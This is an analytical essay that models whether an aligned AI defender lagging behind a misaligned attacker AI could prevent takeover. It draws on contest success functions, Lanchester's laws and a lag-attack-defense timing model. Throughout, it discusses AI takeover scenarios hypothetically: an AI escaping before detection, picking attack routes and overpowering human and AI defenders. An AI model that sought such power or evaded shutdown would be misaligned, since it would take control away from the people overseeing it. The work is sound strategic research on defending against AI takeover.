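Some researchers think that once the gap in intelligence is large enough, the defender's other advantages stop mattering. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that people would easily lose any conflict with an artificial superintelligence. They mostly consider a humanity with no superintelligence of its own. To apply the argument to an aligned AI defender, we also have to assume that a gap between two superhuman systems can be as decisive as the gap between a machine and a person.

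### What "no limit" means

Because a chance of winning can't exceed 100%, an unlimited advantage has to be measured by some other quantity. Let R(L) be the ratio of defender to attacker resources that a defender with lag L needs to keep a stated chance of preventing takeover. The attacker's advantage is unlimited if R(L) grows without limit as L grows. If R(L) levels off instead, a defender with enough resources can tolerate any lag. The same definition works if R(L) is the time the defender needs to prepare before the attack begins.

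How fast R(L) grows can matter more than whether it ever stops. Suppose people have 99 times the attacker's resources, as in Christiano's example, and would need only equal resources at parity. If R(L) doubles with every three months of lag, they can tolerate a lag of about 20 months, even though the attacker's advantage has no limit. If R(L) instead levels off at 1,000, the advantage has a limit, but people still lose once the lag is large enough. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need R(L) only to rise above the resource ratio people actually have, not to grow without limit.

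In a more extreme version of this view, no amount of resources helps the defender beyond a certain lag, because it never works out what to spend them on.

The case for an unlimited advantage has four premises:

1. Ability does not stop near the level of the best people.
2. The world offers courses of action that a weaker mind cannot foresee.
3. Those courses of action let the stronger side win.
4. The gap between the two sides keeps growing.

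### Ability above the human level

In *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the argument to a wide audience, Nick Bostrom pointed to the limits of the brain's hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs about two billion cycles in that time. Bostrom also suggested that people are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilization. They filled that role because they got there first, which is no reason to think they are near the maximum possible intelligence. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala reviewed research on human expertise and concluded that prediction has limits but AI could still improve substantially on human thinking.

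The best-known doubts come from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they see AI as a "normal" technology like electricity. They accept that machines are far better than people at chess, but think few real tasks allow such a large advantage. They argue that in many areas people already do about as well as anyone could, and chance causes most of the remaining errors. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

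A standard measure of forecasting shows what such a ceiling would look like. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower is better. If the best possible estimate of an event's probability is p and a forecaster says f, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

Suppose p is 0.7. A perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, and one who says 0.6 expects 0.22. However intelligent the first forecaster becomes, the advantage on this question stays at 0.01. But p depends on what the forecaster can find out. One who reads the government's private messages may be able to move p close to 0 or 1, which would also change the maximum advantage.

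The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied that there is no reason for the ceiling to be at the human level. The best performer in a city of a million usually beats the best in a village of a hundred, and better methods improve performance further. Professional pundits might have seemed the limit of forecasting in 1980, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock has since identified "superforecasters" who did better, and methods for combining many people's forecasts have outperformed individuals. The group conceded that forecasting was a well-chosen example and might have little room left for improvement.

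*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, lists the predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that events have already proved wrong or soon will. The evidence is clearer in mathematics, where by late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, so the best mathematicians were not near the limit. But success in mathematics doesn't guarantee success in world politics, because a computer can check a proof immediately and nobody can check a political plan that way.

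A small advantage can also be worth a lot if the attacker can use it many times. Someone with a 51% chance of winning each of 10,000 independent, even-money bets will finish ahead about 98% of the time. An attacker could get rich from a slight advantage in forecasting, but it couldn't rely on that advantage to win a single decisive battle.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to measuring intelligence on one scale. They say the important measure is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that people gain power from technology. The AI Futures Project answered that comparing intelligence is hard only when the two sides are close, since Mozart was clearly smarter than a tree shrew. The point about power is still relevant to defenders because they will have AI tools of their own, so the gap that matters is between the attacker and people using those tools.

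### Actions that nobody foresees

According to an encyclopedia article on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict with a superintelligence to a game against Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any person. A human player can be confident of losing without knowing how, because anyone who could predict the program's moves would play as well as it does. They argue that people likewise can't predict how a superintelligence would win.

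Yudkowsky goes further in his earlier writing on what he calls strong cognitive uncontainability. Someone from the tenth century who saw the design of an air conditioner wouldn't understand why it would cool a room, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects the temperature of a gas. A defender in that position could watch the attacker build a weapon without recognizing it as one.

However, some problems have no hidden solutions. Tic-tac-toe ends in a draw when both sides play perfectly, so a child who has learned the right moves can draw against any superintelligence. A valid mathematical proof remains valid no matter who attacks it, which is why defenders are interested in verified software. A weaker mind can also check many solutions that it couldn't have found, as mathematicians do when they study a proof by AI, but this helps a defender only if the defender sees the solution in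 time.

*The Power of Intelligence*, an essay about chaos theory, gives examples of tasks with a provably low ceiling. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially, so prediction eventually fails. Weather forecasts, for instance, become useless after about ten days. If the errors in a system double every day, measuring its starting state a thousand times more accurately extends a useful forecast by ten days. Strictly speaking, the forecast can be extended without limit, but each further ten days requires another thousandfold improvement in accuracy.

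An attacker may be able to avoid this problem by steering events instead of predicting them. A person balancing a broom on one hand can't predict which way it will lean in a minute but can keep correcting it. To steer a society or a war this way, the attacker would need frequent information and many chances to act, and defenders could try to deny it both.

### Planning over long periods

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), apply a similar idea to strategy. They argue that processing more information brings diminishing returns as plans reach further into the future, because unpredictable events overwhelm the details. In replies to readers, they added that complicated rules are more sensitive to noise than simple ones, so a simple rule may do nearly as well over a long period. They expect people to have AI tools that are excellent at short tasks.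 A system that plans for the long term would have to beat people equipped with those tools, and its main advantage would be over long horizons, where intelligence helps least.

If they are right, a defender could be far behind in long-term strategy without much harm, as long as it kept up on shorter tasks such as finding flaws in software.

They also argue that the best chief executives and presidents owe their success to a mixture of qualities, not just exceptional intelligence. This is weak evidence about superintelligence, because very clever people may choose other careers, and differences in intelligence among people may be tiny compared with the difference between a person and a future AI.

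*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* also argues that a large advantage in intelligence can help little, as anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows. A commenter replied that people are still much better than other dogs at getting the bone, since they can distract the dog. The commenter assumes that the more intelligent side can change the situation as well as talk.

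Even if the argument about planning is correct, it applies only to attacks that take a long time. Barak and Edelman themselves describe hacking as a fairly well-specified task where the attacker can verify that a method works. If an attacker can take over through a series of short tasks like this, checking its progress after each, uncertainty about the distant future protects the defender much less.

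### Experiments and factories

An AI that thinks of a weapon still has to obtain it. Bostrom lists several abilities that would help an AI turn intelligence into power, including hacking, manipulating people and inventing technology. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently intelligent system with even a modest connection to the outside world would have little trouble gaining overwhelming power. But new technology usually requires experiments, which take time however fast the researcher thinks.

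Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, one of the online answers that accompany their book. They imagine a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse reduces the trip to 72 minutes, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster. In general, if thinking takes up a fraction f of a project and becomes s times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of

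$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Suppose thinking makes up 90% of the work in a project. A defender that thinks ten times faster than people would finish the project 5.3 times faster than they would, and an attacker that thinks a thousand times faster than people would finish it 9.9 times faster. The attacker would think a hundred times faster than the defender but finish less than twice as fast. Under these assumptions, no attacker could finish more than ten times faster than people, however fast it thought.

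Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a better thinker can also reduce the time it spends on experiments. It can learn more from old data, find a quicker test or run many tests at once. If it isn't sure which of ten theories is correct, it may be able to build a device that works under all of them. They note that engineers put two clocks on the first GPS satellites, one adjusted for Einstein's theory of relativity and one not, so the satellites would work either way. They argue that careful physicists didn't need to wait for the 1919 eclipse to accept Einstein's theory, because it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit.

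These examples show that the ceiling can rise, but they don't show by how much. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, in which scientists kept removing bottlenecks and mapped most of the genome in the project's last two years. Yet the project took 13 years, only two fewer than planned. Einstein's case is about knowing that a theory is true, but people also needed rockets and precise clocks to build GPS. An attacker without factories would face the same kind of delay.

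Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize a different cause of delay, the limits they expect society to place on experiments on people and institutions. They compare this to self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop, partly because developers couldn't safely put poor versions on the road to collect data. The AI Futures Project responded that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a system that learned as efficiently would need far less data. An attacker might also ignore the safety rules, though it would still have to hide its experiments. A law-abiding defender would have to wait for permission, so these limits could slow the defender more than the attacker.

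The remaining premise, that the gap keeps growing, depends on how much AI systems speed up their own improvement. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes an estimate in which limited computing power cuts the returns to AI research by about two thirds, which would leave them too low for software progress to keep accelerating by itself.

### Whether good AIs could restrain bad ones

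If intelligence brings such large advantages, people could try to gain them too by having several superintelligences and relying on the good ones to restrain the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this plan, mainly because they don't think the good ones would exist. In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, they write that a thousand AIs are no help if each has its own strange goals and none cares about people. They give the same reason in *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, where they say that current methods don't produce AIs that do what their operators intend.

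Yudkowsky and Soares say that if developers could make one AI in ten good, the good AIs might strike a deal with the others and secure about a tenth of the universe for people. So even they don't claim that misaligned AIs would necessarily take everything when aligned AIs of similar ability are present.

*Won’t AIs need the rule of law?* argues that superintelligences would have no reason to include people in their agreements, because people would be too weak to threaten them. It doesn't say how far behind aligned AIs could be and still be included, but its reasoning suggests that a weaker aligned AI would get a share if the others would lose more by fighting it than by giving it that share. The aligned AI wouldn't need parity for that, though a larger lag would presumably mean a worse deal.

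Yudkowsky raised another objection in *AGI Ruin*. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* summarizes part of it as the claim that people can't survive simply by making sure that many equally capable AGIs exist. He argued that sufficiently advanced AIs could coordinate by examining each other's code, but that people could not take part. An aligned superintelligence might be able to take part on people's behalf, but if it lagged too far behind, it might be unable to tell from another system's code whether that system would keep a promise.

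### Choosing where to fight

The limits on how much intelligence helps in tic-tac-toe, weather forecasting and long-term planning may not protect anyone if the attacker can choose a different contest. The AI Futures Project illustrates this with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens about Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. In the joke, a good password and an encrypted connection stop ordinary criminals, but Mossad replaces the target's phone with a phone-shaped piece of uranium instead of trying to break the encryption.

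The attacker needs only one route to takeover, so a ceiling on what intelligence can achieve helps the defender only if every route has one. But each route may have several steps, and the attacker has to complete them all. Suppose a plan requires it to steal money, hide, recruit helpers, build a weapon and disable its rivals. It has a 99% chance of completing each of four steps and a 50% chance of completing the fifth, which more intelligence can't improve. If the steps are independent, its overall chance is about 48%. More intelligence could raise that to 50% at most, unless the attacker finds a plan that avoids the fifth step.

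The dispute is therefore partly about whether every route to takeover includes a step where extra intelligence stops helping. Getting access to electricity and factories may be such a step, because an AI needs both and people control them at the start. On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the suggestion that people could just pull the plug. They say a smart AI would escape before anyone knew there was a problem. An escaped AI would still depend on someone's computers and power supply.

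Defenders can also restrict in advance which attacks are possible. If a weapon requires a rare material, governments can guard the supply, so an attacker has to get past the guards or do without it. Defenders can only do this for routes of attack they know about, so the claim that the advantage of superior intelligence has no limit is most plausible for routes they haven't foreseen.

### What evidence would count

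If the advantage of superior intelligence has no limit, the handicap needed to make a game even should keep growing as the gap in ability widens. Games that give the weaker player extra pieces or time test this directly. If the handicap stopped growing as the stronger player improved, that would be evidence of a ceiling in that game, but the result might not carry over to war or politics.

Forecasting tournaments can test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction if AI systems and well-equipped teams of people answer the same questions with the same information. A single AI win would show only that people had not reached the limit. Evidence for unlimited returns would require each new generation of AI to forecast substantially better than the last. If forecasting scores leveled off while AI kept improving at other tasks, that would be evidence for a limit.

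Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes that researchers choose a specific invention, specify the kind and amount of AI available, and estimate how long that AI would take to develop it. Repeating the estimate with smarter AI would show whether the time keeps falling or stops at a minimum set by experiments and construction. Researchers could test the method on inventions that AI systems are about to attempt.

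The claim about unforeseen actions is harder to test, because its supporters say people can't predict those actions. But it implies that stronger systems should often act in ways that weaker ones didn't predict. Researchers could have an older AI system list every way it can find to break into a test network, close those routes, and then let systems three, six and twelve months newer try. If the newer systems kept getting in by methods missing from the list, and did so more often as the gap grew, that would support the claim. If they mostly failed, the older system's list would have been nearly complete, at least for that network.

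Any such test can cover only capability gaps that exist today. A steady trend across small gaps would be some evidence about larger ones, but the advantage could stop growing just beyond the largest gap tested. If the advantage instead seemed to have reached a limit, a discovery just beyond the tested range could make that limit irrelevant.

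## How winning chances depend on skill and resources in models of conflict

Economists who study wars, lawsuits and election campaigns use contest success functions, formulas that turn the strengths of two sides into each side's chance of winning. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) compares them to the production functions that relate a factory's inputs to its output, except that in a conflict the inputs work against each other. With such a formula and an estimate of each side's strength, we can convert a capability lag into a chance of preventing takeover.

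### Ratios and differences

The most common formula is the ratio form. If the defender has strength S_D and the attacker has strength S_A, the defender's chance of winning is

$$P = \frac{S_D^m}{S_D^m + S_A^m}$$

The defender's odds of winning equal the ratio of its strength to its opponent's, raised to the power m, so an advantage in strength matters more when m is larger.

| m | Defender's chance if the attacker is twice as strong | Defender's chance if the attacker is ten times as strong |
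|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 24% |
| 1 | 33% | 9% |
| 2 | 20% | 1% |
| 3 | 11% | 0.1% |

We can think of m as measuring how little luck matters. Suppose each side's performance is its strength multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that, for a suitable random factor, this produces the ratio form, and that a higher m means less randomness. As m approaches infinity, the stronger side's chance of winning approaches 100%.

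Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative, the difference form, in which the chance of winning follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(S_A - S_D)}}$$

In the difference form, k takes the place of m. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited a uniform battlefield where both sides have full information and their weapons never lose effectiveness, and the difference form suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and a winner who gets tired or distracted. A side with no strength always loses under the ratio form, but under the difference form it has some chance of winning, which is 12% if its opponent has a strength of 100 and k is 0.02.

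The two forms give different results when a lag stays the same in months while both sides improve. Suppose AI strength keeps doubling and the defender is always one doubling behind. Under the ratio form with m = 1, the defender's chance of winning stays at 33%. Under the difference form, the same lag could be survivable at first and become fatal later. With k = 0.02, the defender's chance is 27% when its strength is 50 and the attacker's is 100, 12% when they are 100 and 200, and 2% when they are 200 and 400.

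The forms also differ on whether peace is possible. Under the ratio form, two unarmed sides can't stay at peace if each cares only about its own gain, because even a tiny force would be certain to beat an unarmed opponent. Under the difference form, a small force raises the chance of winning only slightly, which may not be worth the effort. In Hirshleifer's example, k is 0.04, the prize is worth 100 units of effort, and neither side gains by arming. Arming would be worthwhile for a larger prize, such as control of the world.

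Elo ratings fit both forms. A player's rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of its strength (Neumann and Gros, 2022, *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*). The expected score therefore depends on the difference between two players' ratings or, equivalently, on the ratio of their strengths, with m = 1. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, describe this as a lottery in which each player can hold any number of tickets, in proportion to its strength, and one random draw decides the winner.

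### Why a lagging defender needs another advantage

A player that lags at all has worse than even odds under the Elo formula and in any other symmetric contest of this kind. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe the general version, in which the defender's chance of winning is f(S_D) / (f(S_D) + f(S_A)), where f can be any increasing function. If S_D is smaller than S_A, f(S_D) is smaller than f(S_A), so the fraction is below one half. To do better, a lagging defender needs more resources, a position that favors defense, or a standard of success that doesn't require winning.

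Garfinkel and Skaperdas include a *defensive advantage* by giving the two strengths different weights. Suppose the defender's position triples its odds of winning, so that it wins 75% of the time against an equally strong attacker. It then has an even chance against an attacker three times as strong if m is 1, but only 1.7 times as strong if m is 2. They note that the defender usually, but not always, has the advantage.

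A defender that only has to *avoid defeat* can also count draws. One formula for this adds a 1 to the denominator:

$$P(\text{defender wins}) = \frac{f_D}{1 + f_D + f_A}, \qquad P(\text{draw}) = \frac{1}{1 + f_D + f_A}$$

If f_D is 1 and f_A is 2, the defender wins 25% of the time, draws 25% and loses 50%, so it avoids defeat half the time despite being half as strong as the attacker. But if both sides become ten times stronger, draws fall to 3% and the defender avoids defeat only 35% of the time. Garfinkel and Skaperdas suggest treating the constant 1 in the formula as a third contestant, Nature, whose strength never changes and whose victory is a draw. In this model, stalemates become rare as both AIs improve, so a defender that relies on them could tolerate less and less lag.

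*Greater resources* help the defender win only if it uses them to fight. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a model in which each side divides its resources between weapons and useful production, and the winner takes everything the two sides produce. The poorer side puts a larger share into weapons. If m is 1 and the sides have 120 and 80 units, each spends 50 on weapons, so they have equal chances of winning. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power.

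The paradox weakens when one side is far richer. If people have 99 units of resources and the attacker has one, the attacker spends its whole unit on weapons, and people do best in this model by spending nine. That gives them a 90% chance of winning, although spending all 99 would give them a 99% chance. People who would die if they lost should spend more than nine, because the model counts only the goods they would lose.

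### Numbers against quality

So far, strength has been a single quantity, but the defender may have many weak units and the attacker a few strong ones. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester published two laws for comparing such forces.

The linear law describes a series of duels, in which only one soldier on each side fights at a time. An army's strength is then its number of soldiers multiplied by the quality of each, so a tenfold advantage in numbers offsets a tenfold disadvantage in quality. The same law applies when both sides fire blindly into an area, because a larger force also gives the enemy more targets to hit.

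The square law describes aimed fire at a distance, where every unit can attack any enemy. Let N_D and N_A be the numbers of defending and attacking units, and let q_D and q_A be how many enemies each unit destroys per hour. The losses are

$$\frac{dN_D}{dt} = -q_A N_A, \qquad \frac{dN_A}{dt} = -q_D N_D$$

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that q_D N_D² − q_A N_A² stays constant during the battle, so the side with the larger value of qN² wins. A tenfold advantage in numbers now offsets a hundredfold disadvantage in quality. *Categorizing and Harmonizing Natural, Technological, and Socio-Economic Perils* describes an army's effectiveness as growing with the square of its numbers but only in proportion to its fighting ability. A larger army does more damage and also suffers less, because it destroys its enemies sooner.

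Suppose 1,000 defending drones meet 100 attacking drones that are each 50 times as effective. Under the linear law, the defender's strength is 1,000 and the attacker's is 5,000, so the attacker wins. Under the square law, the defender's strength is 1,000,000 and the attacker's is 500,000, so the defender wins with about 700 drones left.

Which law fits better depends on whether several units on the larger side can attack one opponent at once. *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* makes the same distinction for animals, separating such battles from those made up of duels. Obstacles make it harder for the larger side to combine its attacks. *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare* found that small armies of strong soldiers did better in complex terrain, first in simulated battles in a computer game and then in fights between large and small ants.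 If an attacker has a few very capable units and the defender has many weaker ones, the attacker would therefore prefer a cramped battlefield and the defender an open one.

Real battles may follow neither law. Using data from several air campaigns, Horwood, MacKay and Price found that air combat doesn't obey the square law and that its results are asymmetric between attack and defense.

*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) simulated one swarm of drones attacking a target and another defending it. The number of defenders needed was proportional to the number of attackers multiplied by a firing-rate factor, which was the ratio of the attackers' firing rate to the defenders' raised to the power of about 0.6. The exponent would be 1 under the linear law and 0.5 under the square law. At 0.6, a tenfold advantage in numbers offsets a disadvantage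 of about 46-fold in firing rate.

In one of these simulations, 40 attackers beat 40 defenders who had the same weapons. The attackers' program made them fly around the defenders, who then had to chase them.

### Whether copies of an AI count as numbers

If each copy of the attacker's model needs ten times as much computing power as a copy of the defender's, the same hardware can run ten copies of the defender's model for each copy of the attacker's. If the copies control drones that shoot at each other, each copy might count as one unit in Lanchester's square law. But a program that fails to break into a computer isn't destroyed, and its owner can restore a deleted copy from a backup, so Lanchester's equations describe cyberattacks poorly.

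Copies can still help by dividing up a search. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) found that an AI trained to play the board game Hex wins about two thirds of its games against an opponent trained with half as much computing power. The paper suggests a simple model that gives the same result, in which a player with twice the computing power draws twice as many random numbers and the highest number wins. If extra copies work like extra draws, ten copies would beat one copy of the same AI about 91% of the time.

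However, a more capable attacker may draw from a better set of numbers. Suppose the quality of each side's ideas follows a bell curve, and the attacker's curve has a higher average. The defender's best idea out of 1,000 will typically be about 3.24 standard deviations above the defender's average, and its best out of a million about 4.86. A thousand defending copies could then match one attacking copy whose average is 3.24 standard deviations higher, but a million copies would make up for only 1.62 more. If an attack depends on an idea that the defender's model can't have, no number of copies will find it.

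Large groups also have to coordinate. *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* reviewed studies of conflicts between animal groups and found that the larger group usually won. Vervet monkeys were an exception. Their larger groups were more spread out, and spread-out groups won less often. Copies of one AI may coordinate better than monkeys, but a defense divided among rival companies and governments could have similar trouble coordinating.

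### Solving for the tolerable gap

These models can be combined to calculate how much better the attacker's units can be. Suppose the defender has r times as many units, each attacking unit is g times as good, and the defender requires a chance p of survival. Let s be 1 under the linear law and 2 under the square law. The defender's strength divided by the attacker's is rˢ/g, and putting this into the ratio form gives the largest tolerable quality gap:

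$$g = r^s \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/m}$$

Lanchester's equations are deterministic, which corresponds to an infinite m. This calculation uses his measures of strength but allows for luck. The table shows the tolerable gap under the linear law for a defender with ten times as many units.

| m | 50% survival | 90% survival | 99% survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
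| 2 | 10 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 10 | 5.8 | 3.2 |

Where the number is below 1, the defender's units have to be better than the attacker's. With m = 1, for example, a defender that wants 99% safety needs ten times as many units as the attacker, and each must be ten times as good. Under the square law, every number in the table is ten times as large.

If the defender needs only even odds, m makes no difference, but it matters a great deal for high levels of safety, because a defender that is stronger overall can still lose through bad luck. A higher m lowers the chance of winning for a defender that is weaker overall and raises it for one that is stronger.

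If quality doubles every 3.6 months, as the time horizons that METR measured in 2026 did, a tenfold gap is a lag of about 12 months. For 90% survival, the tolerable lag is about six months if m is 2 and about two weeks if m is 1. For 99% survival, it is zero if m is 2. These figures assume that fighting quality grows in proportion to the time horizon, which nobody has shown.

A larger majority helps, but less than one might expect. In Christiano's example, people have 99 times the attacker's resources. If they used them all and m = 1, they could be 11 times worse in quality and still have a 90% chance of survival, but a 99% chance would require matching the attacker's quality.

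### Repeated attacks

The table covers a single takeover attempt. The chances of surviving independent attempts multiply, so a defender with a 99% chance of surviving each one has only about a 37% chance of surviving 100.

Fogelson and colleagues use the same arithmetic to explain AI time horizons, treating a long task as a series of steps that must all succeed. Applied to attacks, this arithmetic implies that the same defender's chance of stopping every attempt falls to 50% after about 69 attempts.

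To have a 90% chance of surviving 100 attempts, a defender needs about a 99.9% chance of surviving each one, so its odds on each attempt must be about 100 times higher than if it faced only one. In the ratio form, this divides the quality gap it can tolerate by about 100 if m is 1 and by about ten if m is 2. With m = 2, the defender in the table could tolerate a gap of 3.3 for one attempt, but for 100 attempts its units would have to be about three times as good as the attacker's.

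Real attempts are unlikely to be fully independent. If the 1% is the chance that the whole defense rests on a mistake, the first attack will reveal any such mistake, and the defender has a 99% chance of surviving all 100 attempts. If the defender also learns from each attack and halves the next one's chance of success, starting from 1%, it has about a 98% chance of surviving any number of attacks.

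Each attempt may also use up some of the attacker's resources. Suppose an attacker would have a 1% chance of winning if it put all its resources into one attack, but it instead divides them equally among 100 attacks, and the defender can meet each with its full strength. In the ratio form with m = 1, the chance that at least one attack succeeds stays at about 1%. With m = 2 it falls to about 0.01%, and with m = 0.5 it rises to almost 10%. Many small attacks are therefore most dangerous where luck plays a large part, or where each attempt uses almost none of the attacker's resources.

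### What the models can't settle

Nobody has measured m for a conflict between AI systems. In 2007, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of contest success functions for any kind of conflict.

The closest measurements come from board games. Neumann and Gros trained over 2,000 AI players of Connect Four and Pentago and found that playing strength grew as the 0.55 power of training compute in both games. They calculated a power of about 1.3 from earlier data on Hex. A player with ten times its opponent's training compute would therefore win about 78% of the time in the first two games and about 95% in Hex. If similar board games differ this much, we can infer little about m in a war from them. In Connect Four and Pentago, making the models larger also stopped improving their play once it was close to perfect.

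Multiplying skill by resources may not give the right measure of strength either. In the drone simulations by Clark and colleagues, the attacking swarm became effectively at least ten times larger when the defenders' weapons had too short a range. A modest shortfall in one ability thus canceled a large advantage in numbers. Similarly, if a defending AI can't detect an intrusion, running more copies of it may add little.

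Some defensive tasks have a fixed difficulty, such as making a vaccine against a known virus. A lagging AI may eventually do these almost perfectly, even while the attacker's lead keeps growing. Similarly, Fogelson and colleagues point out that any budget smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, even though the best chess programs are still far ahead of the phone's. The ratio form applies only when the task becomes harder as the attacker improves.

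Recent models of AI conflict mostly do without these measurements. Mohseni's bargaining model sets each side's losses from conflict directly instead of calculating them from the two sides' strengths, and in most of its results the AI's losses are zero. Researchers could calculate these losses with a contest success function, but only if they could estimate m.

The formulas also compare the two sides at a single moment, as if both were ready to fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe their model of AI conflict as a contest success function with no randomness, in which the result depends on how long each side needs to prepare.

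## Attack time, defense time and lag time

A defender can lose simply because the attack comes before its defenses are ready. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, models this race. The Center for AI Safety's *Cameron Kirk-Giannini* page lists no journal for it, though the page marks another paper by the pair as published.

Their Lag-Attack-Defense model is about any two power-seeking AGIs. They wanted to know whether the first would eliminate the second or have to share the world with it, and neither needs to be aligned. To apply the model here, we have to let the first AGI be the misaligned attacker and the second the aligned defender. It has four durations:

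- Takeoff time (TT) is how long an AGI needs, from when it first exists, until it acts on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defense.
- Lag time (LT) is how much later the defender's takeoff starts than the attacker's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AGI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defense time (DT) is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defense.

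An attack permanently disempowers a rival that hasn't finished its defense, and a finished defense always works. Counting from the start of the attacker's takeoff, the attacker can strike at TT + AT, and the defender is ready at LT + TT + DT. The attacker therefore wins if

$$TT + AT < LT + TT + DT, \quad\text{or}\quad AT < LT + DT$$

The tolerable lag is then

$$LT_{max} = AT - DT$$

If an attack takes ten months and a defense takes four, the defender can be up to six months behind the attacker in capability. If the defense takes as long as the attack, the defender can't be behind at all, and if it takes longer, the defender loses even when the two are equally capable.

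Takeoff time cancels out because both sides spend the same amount of time on it. A one-week takeoff and a ten-year takeoff give the same result if the other three durations don't change.

Bostrom also thought the shape of the takeoff mattered. In an example that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote, one project is six months ahead of another. Each project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to AI that mainly drives its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival finishes the first stage, which Bostrom considered decisive. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a finished defense stops any attacker, however intelligent, so this advantage is decisive only if it makes the attack faster.

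### Who is right about six months

Kokotajlo feared that aligned AIs six months behind would lose, but was more hopeful about a three-month lag. Davidson thought six months seemed fine. The formula shows which attack and defense times would make each of them right.

| Attack time (months) | Defense time (months) | Tolerable lag (months) | Three months behind | Six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
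| 24 | 6 | 18 | survives | survives |
| 24 | 20 | 4 | survives | loses |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | survives | loses |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | loses | loses |

Taken literally, Kokotajlo's view holds only if attacks take between three and six months longer than defenses, and Davidson's only if the difference is more than six months. Davidson based his view on the years it takes to build physical infrastructure, but many defenses are physical infrastructure too. If an attack takes two years and the defenses take 20 months to install, a six-month lag is fatal even though the attack is slow.

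The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that open Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly three to seven months, so lags of the disputed size already exist between developers. It adds that armed forces need years to turn new AI into a battlefield advantage. This would slow both attacks and defenses that depended on a human army.

### When the durations are uncertain

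Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer two ways to calculate the attacker's chances without knowing the exact durations. One uses only the order of the attack, defense and lag times from shortest to longest. The attacker is sure to win if either the lag or the defense time is longer than the attack time, which is true in four of the six possible orders. In their example, the lag is probably months, while attack and defense take days. They give those four orders a combined probability of 92%, so the attacker's chance of winning is at least that high.

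The other method gives each duration a normal distribution, or bell curve. In one example, the lag averages 15, the attack time 30 and the defense time 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. On average, the defender is ready 12 units of time before the attack. The standard deviation of that margin is √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4, so the attacker wins about 0.3% of the time. If the lag averages 60 and the attack time 6, the attacker is almost certain to win.

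The 0.3% depends on knowing the attack time quite precisely. If its standard deviation were 10 instead of 3, the attacker would win about 13% of the time.

Some attacks also have no schedule. An attacker looking for a flaw in a program might find one on the first day or after a year. If the attacker is equally likely to succeed at any moment, the attack time follows an exponential distribution. With the same average attack time of 30, the attacker would win about 45% of the time against a defender that needed 18 to catch up and prepare.

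The table shows the tolerable average lag when the attack time averages 30 and the defense time averages 3.

| Attack time | 50% survival | 90% survival | 99% survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 3 | 27 | 21 | 17 |
| Normal, standard deviation 10 | 27 | 14 | 3 |
| Exponential | 18 | 0 | −3 |

A defender that wants 90% safety can therefore lag far behind an attacker that has to build factories on a predictable schedule, but it must be as capable as an attacker that could succeed by chance at any time.

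*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) applies the exponential distribution to defenses that respond only once an attack is under way. If harm occurs at rate α, detection at rate δ, and stopping the attack takes a further time m, the chance of preventing harm is

$$P = \frac{\delta}{\alpha + \delta}\, e^{-\alpha m}$$

In its illustration, α is 0.02 per second, so an attack does harm after 50 seconds on average. If stopping the attack takes ten seconds, even instant detection prevents harm only 82% of the time. If the response takes a minute because a person has to approve it, the maximum falls to 30%. A defender with better AI might detect attacks sooner, but it still couldn't prevent harm more than 30% of the time unless people let it act faster.

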